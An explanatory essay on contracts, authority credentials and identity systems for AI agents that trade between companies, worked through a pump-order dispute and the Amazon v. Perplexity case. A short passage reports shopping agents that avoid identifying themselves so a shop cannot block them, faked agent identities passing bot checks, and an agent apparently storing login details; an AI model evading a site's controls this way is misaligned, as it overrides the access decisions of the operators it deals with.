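The root contract must at least specify what the agents may do, who owns the resulting data, who bears which losses, and when the companies may audit and test. It also sets the events that revoke an agent's authority, the notice and repair periods before revocation, the fallback if an agent fails, the procedure for disputes, and the available recourse, such as a guarantee, escrow or insurance. Software can check some of these terms each time an agent acts. For example, if the purchasing agent asked the sales agent for another customer's price list, the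 system would refuse and record the request.

The head agreement can also cover the agents' authority without revealing anyone's limits. Each company promises that its agents have valid internal mandates, and proves that those documents exist without disclosing their contents. If the promise is false, the other company can claim for breach of the head agreement. The manufacturer then doesn't have to persuade a court that the sales agent seemed authorized.

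Blycha and colleagues also address contracts that combine prose with code. The code determines what the software allows when an agent acts, but the prose prevails in a later dispute unless the parties have chosen otherwise. If lateness for the discount were measured by clock time in the code and by calendar days in the prose, an arbitrator would follow the prose.

The CERC is part of a larger design that includes national registries of agents and special enforcement software. Blycha and colleagues leave the formal specification and practical testing to later work. But most of the terms in a head agreement don't need a registry, and two companies could put them in an ordinary supply agreement now.

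| | Head agreement | Terms attached to each order |
|---|---|---|
| Who agrees to the rules | People, before trading starts | The agents, during the deal |
| First order from a stranger | Waits for the companies to sign | Can go ahead at once |
| Authority | Each company vouches for its agents | The buyer or seller has to check each time |
| Audit of the other side's records | A right fixed in advance | Only if the order's terms include it |
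| Price, date and discount | Left to each order | Included |

The main drawback of head agreements is that a market can need so many of them. In the earlier example, 200 manufacturers and 300 suppliers could need 60,000. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner describe an alternative in which a marketplace puts the rules for its users' agents in its contract with each user. The same market would then need 500 contracts.

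For companies that trade regularly, the best arrangement is probably a head agreement that sets the rules and a signed, hashed record of each order. For valuable deals, Reid and colleagues recommend specifying arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods in advance, though they caution that people can unwind a deal only at human speed.

The head agreement is also the safest place for an arbitration clause. Arbitrators get their power from the parties' consent, so a supplier that denies its agent's authority may also deny that the agent could agree to arbitration, which requires special authority in some countries. A clause that directors signed on paper avoids this argument, and courts in more than 170 countries will generally enforce the resulting award under the New York Convention.

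### Three rulings on the pumps

#### Full records

The companies have a head agreement that names an arbitrator to decide small disputes from documents alone for a fixed fee. Both agents signed the pump record, and the supplier's grant allows late discounts of up to 10%.

The missing review doesn't help the supplier, because the head agreement lets its agent sell without human review. The agent had actual authority to offer the discount, so the arbitrator doesn't need to consider whether it appeared to have authority. The supplier might still attack the discount as a penalty, since many legal systems let judges strike out or reduce excessive payments for breach. But 2% a week, capped at 10%, is unlikely to count as excessive. The auditor's findings establish the dates, and the manufacturer keeps the €720.

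#### No authority credential

In a variation of this case, the supplier has issued no grant. The purchasing agent never asked for one, no head agreement confirms the sales agent's authority, and the supplier insists that its agent had instructions not to offer discounts.

The manufacturer probably wins on apparent authority, because the supplier publicly let the agent negotiate orders and sign with a certified key, and nothing on the supplier's website warned customers about discounts. The manufacturer would probably lose if the supplier had published such a warning, or had rejected the same discount from the same agent a month earlier.

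Ratification may also bind the supplier, which shipped 40 pumps and invoiced €18,000 under the signed record. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that McCormack and the law professor David Hoffman see ratification as one way companies can become bound by their agents' contracts. Ratification normally requires knowledge of the main terms, so the supplier can reply that nobody there had read the discount. But it generally can't ratify only the parts it likes. If it disowns the agent's deal, it loses the agreed price of €450 per pump along with the discount, and has to argue about what the pumps were worth.

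#### No agreed forum

In the last version, the records are complete but the companies never chose a court, an arbitrator or a governing law. The supplier can't force the manufacturer into arbitration, so it has to find a court.

If both companies are in the EU, the supplier would normally sue in the manufacturer's country, which is also where the pumps arrived. That court would usually apply the law of the supplier's country, or the UN convention on the sale of goods if it covers the deal. If the companies are in different member states, a simplified European procedure handles most claims of up to €5,000 mainly in writing, without requiring a lawyer. The signed record should still persuade the judge to rule for the manufacturer.

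Few suppliers would go that far for €720, and the manufacturer has an advantage because it already has the money. If it had paid the full €18,000 in advance, it would have to pursue the supplier instead, perhaps in a country whose courts it doesn't know. If the supplier were outside the EU, the manufacturer might win a judgment at home that courts in the supplier's country wouldn't enforce.

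## Who should issue agent identities and vouch for them?

In all three versions of the pump dispute, the manufacturer knew which company ran the sales agent because somebody it trusted had linked the agent's key to the supplier. Governments, payment companies, standards bodies and makers of decentralized identity software now compete to provide that link or to set the rules for it.

| Possible issuer | What it already knows | What it gains |
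|---|---|---|
| State or company register | Which companies exist and who may sign for them | Oversight of agents on its territory |
| Payment network or platform | Which buyers and sellers pay their debts | More transactions, and a say over competitors' agents |
| Industry standards body | How to test software against a specification | Rules that suit its members |
| Open network of issuers | Whatever each issuer has checked | Customers who don't want a single gatekeeper |

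### States and company registers

Company registers hold the most useful information for a lawsuit, which is the company's legal name and address. The vLEI, the signed company credential described earlier, builds on these registers to identify the company, which then vouches for its own agents.

China registers the agents themselves. Under its national standard GB/Z 185-2026, registration providers verify each agent, give it a unique code and issue its credentials, according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026). The providers can later suspend or revoke the agent's identity. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact. *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that organizers issued more than 2,000 codes at a conference in Beijing.

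The standard is guidance for now, but the regulator plans to make the identity codes mandatory after pilot tests, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*. A European manufacturer whose purchasing agent orders from a Chinese supplier might then need a Chinese code for that agent, and the registration provider could cut the manufacturer off from its supplier by suspending the code.

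Central registration also scales badly. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million machine identities in companies, which outnumbered human ones by 144 to 1. At that ratio, a manufacturer with 500 employees would have 72,000 machine identities. Most of them presumably belong to ordinary programs rather than agents, but it would be impractical for a company that starts sub-agents all day to wait for an outside office to verify each one.

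Estonia plans a narrower system of "AI ID codes" for agents that act for people, companies or organizations within defined limits. The prime minister backed the plan in June 2026, according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). The limits could restrict an agent to viewing data, or to making payments up to a fixed amount, according to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*. A payment limit would resemble the purchasing agent's €20,000 grant, except that the state's system would recognize it.

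The WE BUILD Consortium wants to build agent identities on the EU's digital identity wallets, which hold credentials for people and organizations. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* describes its proposal, a "non-paper", or informal policy document with no legal force. Otsuka and colleagues object that the EU designed the wallets for citizens rather than agents. The supporting systems are also unfinished. In Estonia, a first version of the register for organizations that accept the wallet is due at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to the state's information systems authority (RIA) in *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*.

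### Payment companies and platforms

Visa and Mastercard already connect millions of shops to buyers those shops have never met, and they have rules for who bears the loss when a payment goes wrong. With Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent signs each request it sends to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a public key in a directory that Visa runs. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives each one payment tokens tied to that agent and the customer's instructions.

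Customers can already use these systems, which gives them an advantage over most of the others. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that Agent Pay supports purchases in travel, retail and financial planning.

A card network can approve the manufacturer's purchasing agent, but that doesn't establish whether the supplier's sales agent may offer a discount on the pumps. The manufacturer also pays for the pumps by invoice weeks after delivery, not by card. A payment company that vouches for agents has a conflict of interest, because it can refuse to vouch for a competitor's agents or charge more for it. Platforms have the same conflict, especially those that sell goods and offer their own shopping agents.

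### Standards bodies

The FIDO Alliance is best known for passkeys, which replace passwords with cryptographic keys. According to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, the alliance has one working group developing the Agent Payments Protocol and another on agent authentication, to which Proof plans to submit x401.

Shikiar argues for this route because he thinks no single company should decide who is on the other end of every transaction. He says competitors can share the basic technology and compete on everything else. FIDO would write or certify the shared part, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but passkeys are a reasonable precedent.

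However, a standards body doesn't vouch for anyone. Shikiar describes FIDO's main product for credential wallets as a certification program. It would test whether a wallet handles credentials correctly, but a certified wallet can still hold a correctly formatted credential from a careless issuer.

NIST is further from a usable result. In their April 2026 review, Otsuka and colleagues say its concept paper on agent identity takes a sound direction but gives no guidance that a company could implement. They also list a separate AI Agent Standards Initiative, which the US government began in February.

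### Open systems with trust lists

With decentralized identifiers, the supplier still has to decide which issuers' credentials to trust. *Trust lists* are meant to help. A trade association, for example, could publish a signed list of issuers it has checked, and the supplier's software would accept credentials only from those.

Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* reports on a white paper by Indicio, which sells this technology. One attraction of the technology is that existing institutions can issue credentials. Indicio sees banks as candidates to vouch for buyers, and in September 2026 five US regulators said banks may accept verifiable credentials when checking customers' identities.

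The list mostly moves central authority to whoever maintains it. If most pump suppliers follow one association's list, companies that rely on an issuer the association rejects can't deal with those suppliers, and the issuer loses customers. Suppliers can switch to another list more easily than they could switch away from a government or a card network.

Indicio has shown that an agent can verify a person's credential without human review. It plans to have two agents identify each other and check each other's authority, but has not yet done so. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin have already built a prototype in which agents used such credentials to establish trust across organizations.

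For the pump order, it still seems best for the manufacturer to sign the agent's credential with its company key and for a company register to vouch for the manufacturer. The register checks facts that change slowly, such as who the directors are, while the manufacturer knows which agents it started this morning and what each may spend. Payment companies could go on checking payments, and standards bodies could make sure the supplier's software can read the credential.

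### Must every agent identify itself?

China's standard requires identification before any interaction. Estonia would reserve its codes for agents with considerable decision-making power, according to CPO Magazine. Estonia's narrower rule seems sufficient for most trade. A purchasing agent that reads a catalogue takes on no obligation, and people read catalogues anonymously too. The supplier needs the company's name once the agent signs an order.

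Requests for quotes call for an intermediate level of identification. An agent that asks 5,000 suppliers for a price creates work for each of them without committing to buy anything. A supplier could reasonably require proof that a registered company is behind the request, and ask for the company's name only when there is an order.

Online shops often want to know whether a visitor is software at all. This is part of the dispute in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Perplexity declined to let Amazon recognize and block the assistant by sending an identifying "user-agent string", a line of text in which a browser describes itself.

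Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), but the appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court set the order aside. It held that the federal law concerns access by a person and that the assistant is only a tool, so the user had accessed Amazon (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The software's design mattered because the user's own browser communicated with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent back instructions (National Law Review, *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*). A court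 might therefore rule differently on an agent that contacts Amazon directly from its provider's servers.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left its decision in place on 10 September. Amazon then amended its complaint. On 1 December, Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reported that the district judge had removed some claims from the amended complaint but let those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

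None of these rulings settles whether a shopping agent must identify itself. The Ninth Circuit limited its decision to the meaning of "access" on the facts before it, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. A shop can therefore use its terms to require that agents identify themselves. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks how this affects users, whom Amazon might pursue instead of Perplexity.

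Amazon is already relying on its terms against another agent, Meta's assistant Muse. In September it blocked Muse and told Muse users that an unauthorized agent violates the conditions they had agreed to. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon complains Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had said in its launch announcement that Muse can't see passwords.

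Amazon also wants shopping agents to respect a shop's decision not to take part, so an agent that identifies itself may be blocked sooner. Perplexity accuses Amazon of trying to suppress a product that undermines its advertising. The pump supplier has much less reason to turn agents away, because it has no advertising to protect and wants the order.

A user-agent string is weak evidence of an agent's identity because any program can send any text. DataDome, which sells protection against bots, found that about 80% of the sites it tested let agents with faked identities through. Signed requests such as Visa's would let sites catch the fakes, but they don't help if an agent leaves out the signature and poses as a person.

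### What a permanent identifier gives away

Suppose the purchasing agent shows the same identifier to three suppliers. If they compare records, or all use the same sales software, they learn that the manufacturer asked for 40 pumps three times in one week and accepted none of the prices. They can guess that the manufacturer is in a hurry and stop offering discounts. Indicio also warns that sellers could use a persistent identity to set a different price for each buyer.

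The manufacturer could use a separate pseudonym for each supplier:

n = H(s ‖ supplier's identifier)

Here s is a long random secret tied to the manufacturer's credential. The same supplier always sees the same n, but two suppliers can't tell that their pseudonyms belong to one company. A zero-knowledge proof can show that n comes from a secret the issuer certified. If the issuer certifies only one secret per company, a customer that failed to pay can't return to the same supplier under a new pseudonym. The customer could still cheat every other supplier once, because suppliers can't warn each other about it.

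The pseudonym is useful only while the manufacturer collects quotes. The supplier needs a company name for the invoice and a delivery address, and an unusual request may reveal the manufacturer's identity earlier.

The issuer also learns who is trading with whom if it answers every status check. The supplier can avoid this by regularly downloading the whole list of revoked credentials, though its copy may be a few hours old. China's codes, by contrast, are meant to be traceable, which the ministry presents as a benefit.

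### Who is left out?

Suppose a credential costs €100 a year, including the paperwork. That is 10 cents an order for a supplier with 1,000 orders a year, but €25 an order for a workshop that sells pumps four times a year. Registration can also be a barrier. A sole trader may not appear in any company register, and a firm may come from a country whose register the issuer doesn't accept. In either case, an honest, well-built agent could still fail the first check.

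If credentials were free, fraudsters would collect thousands of them, as they did with identities on the ERC-8004 blockchain registries. Limiting each registered company to one credential restrains fraudsters better than charging a high price, although a determined fraudster can set up shell companies.

Suppliers can also ask for less proof of identity when the stakes are low. A buyer that pays in advance hardly needs an identity, and a new supplier could accept escrow until it has a record of deliveries. Indicio argues that cheap verification would even help small firms by making small and cross-border orders worth the trouble. This is plausible, but Indicio has an interest in the claim because it sells verification.

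### Who pays for a false credential?

If an issuer carelessly gives a fraudster a credential in the manufacturer's name, the fraudster can order 40 pumps on credit, have them delivered to a rented warehouse and disappear. The manufacturer had no part in the order and probably owes nothing, so the supplier, having lost €18,000, seeks compensation from the issuer.

In the EU, the eIDAS regulation makes providers of electronic trust services liable for damage they cause intentionally or negligently by breaking its rules. The supplier has to prove that the provider was at fault, unless the provider is qualified, in which case the provider has to prove that it wasn't. This is a good reason to prefer a qualified issuer for large orders.

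Providers may limit their liability if they tell customers beforehand. Suppose the limit is €10,000 for each credential and the fraudster used one credential to cheat 20 suppliers of €18,000 each. The suppliers would lose €360,000 in total and get back €500 each. An issuer may also go out of business. After hackers obtained hundreds of false certificates from the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar in 2011, browser makers stopped accepting its certificates and it went bankrupt within weeks.

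An issuer is responsible only for what it checked. If the credential is genuine but the manufacturer's agent orders 400 pumps by mistake, the register that confirmed the company's name is not at fault. Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents, so that loss falls under ordinary contract law. In open systems, it is also unclear whether the publisher of the trust list is liable, because it may have promised nothing to the companies that rely on the list.

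### Will one issuer's identities work elsewhere?

Otsuka and colleagues find that commercial agent identity products differ in their credential formats, the authorities they trust and how they describe delegated power. Each difference can stop the pump order at a different point. The supplier's software may be unable to read the credential, or may read it but not recognize the issuer. It may also accept both but treat a limit of €20,000 per month as €20,000 per order.

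Certification can fix the first problem, and trust lists can reduce the second. The third requires shared definitions, which are harder to agree on. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are working to make their agent protocols compatible, according to *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026). China's standard introduces its own protocol, and SESEC expects China to propose it to international bodies later.

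Until the systems converge, a manufacturer that buys in several markets may need several credentials for one agent. If they all contain the same public key, anyone who sees two of them can tell that they belong to the same agent, even if they use different pseudonyms. If each has its own key, the manufacturer has more keys to protect and more issuers to notify after a theft.

### How many agents have an identity?

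Nobody has published a reliable count. Apart from the ERC-8004 study described earlier, most available figures come from organizations with something to sell or promote.

| Evidence | Source and method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2,000 Chinese identity codes | Conference announcement, reported by Chinese state media | Counts codes issued, not codes in use |
| 46% of technical leaders' firms authenticate agents with shared API keys | Vendor survey of over 1,600 people by Gravitee | Gravitee sells software for managing APIs and agents |
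| Visa's agent purchases went from pilot to deployment within a year | Visa's own data, cited by Shikiar | Gives no share of purchases and comes from an interested company |

The Gravitee figure closely matches the 45.6% that Otsuka and colleagues cite, so both probably come from the same survey and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

Passkeys suggest that agent identity systems may take a long time to deploy widely. Passkeys have one main standard, the backing of the largest technology companies and a simple purpose, logging people in. Yet only 13% of organizations have deployed them at scale, although 93% have started to adopt them, according to data from FIDO and the security company HID.
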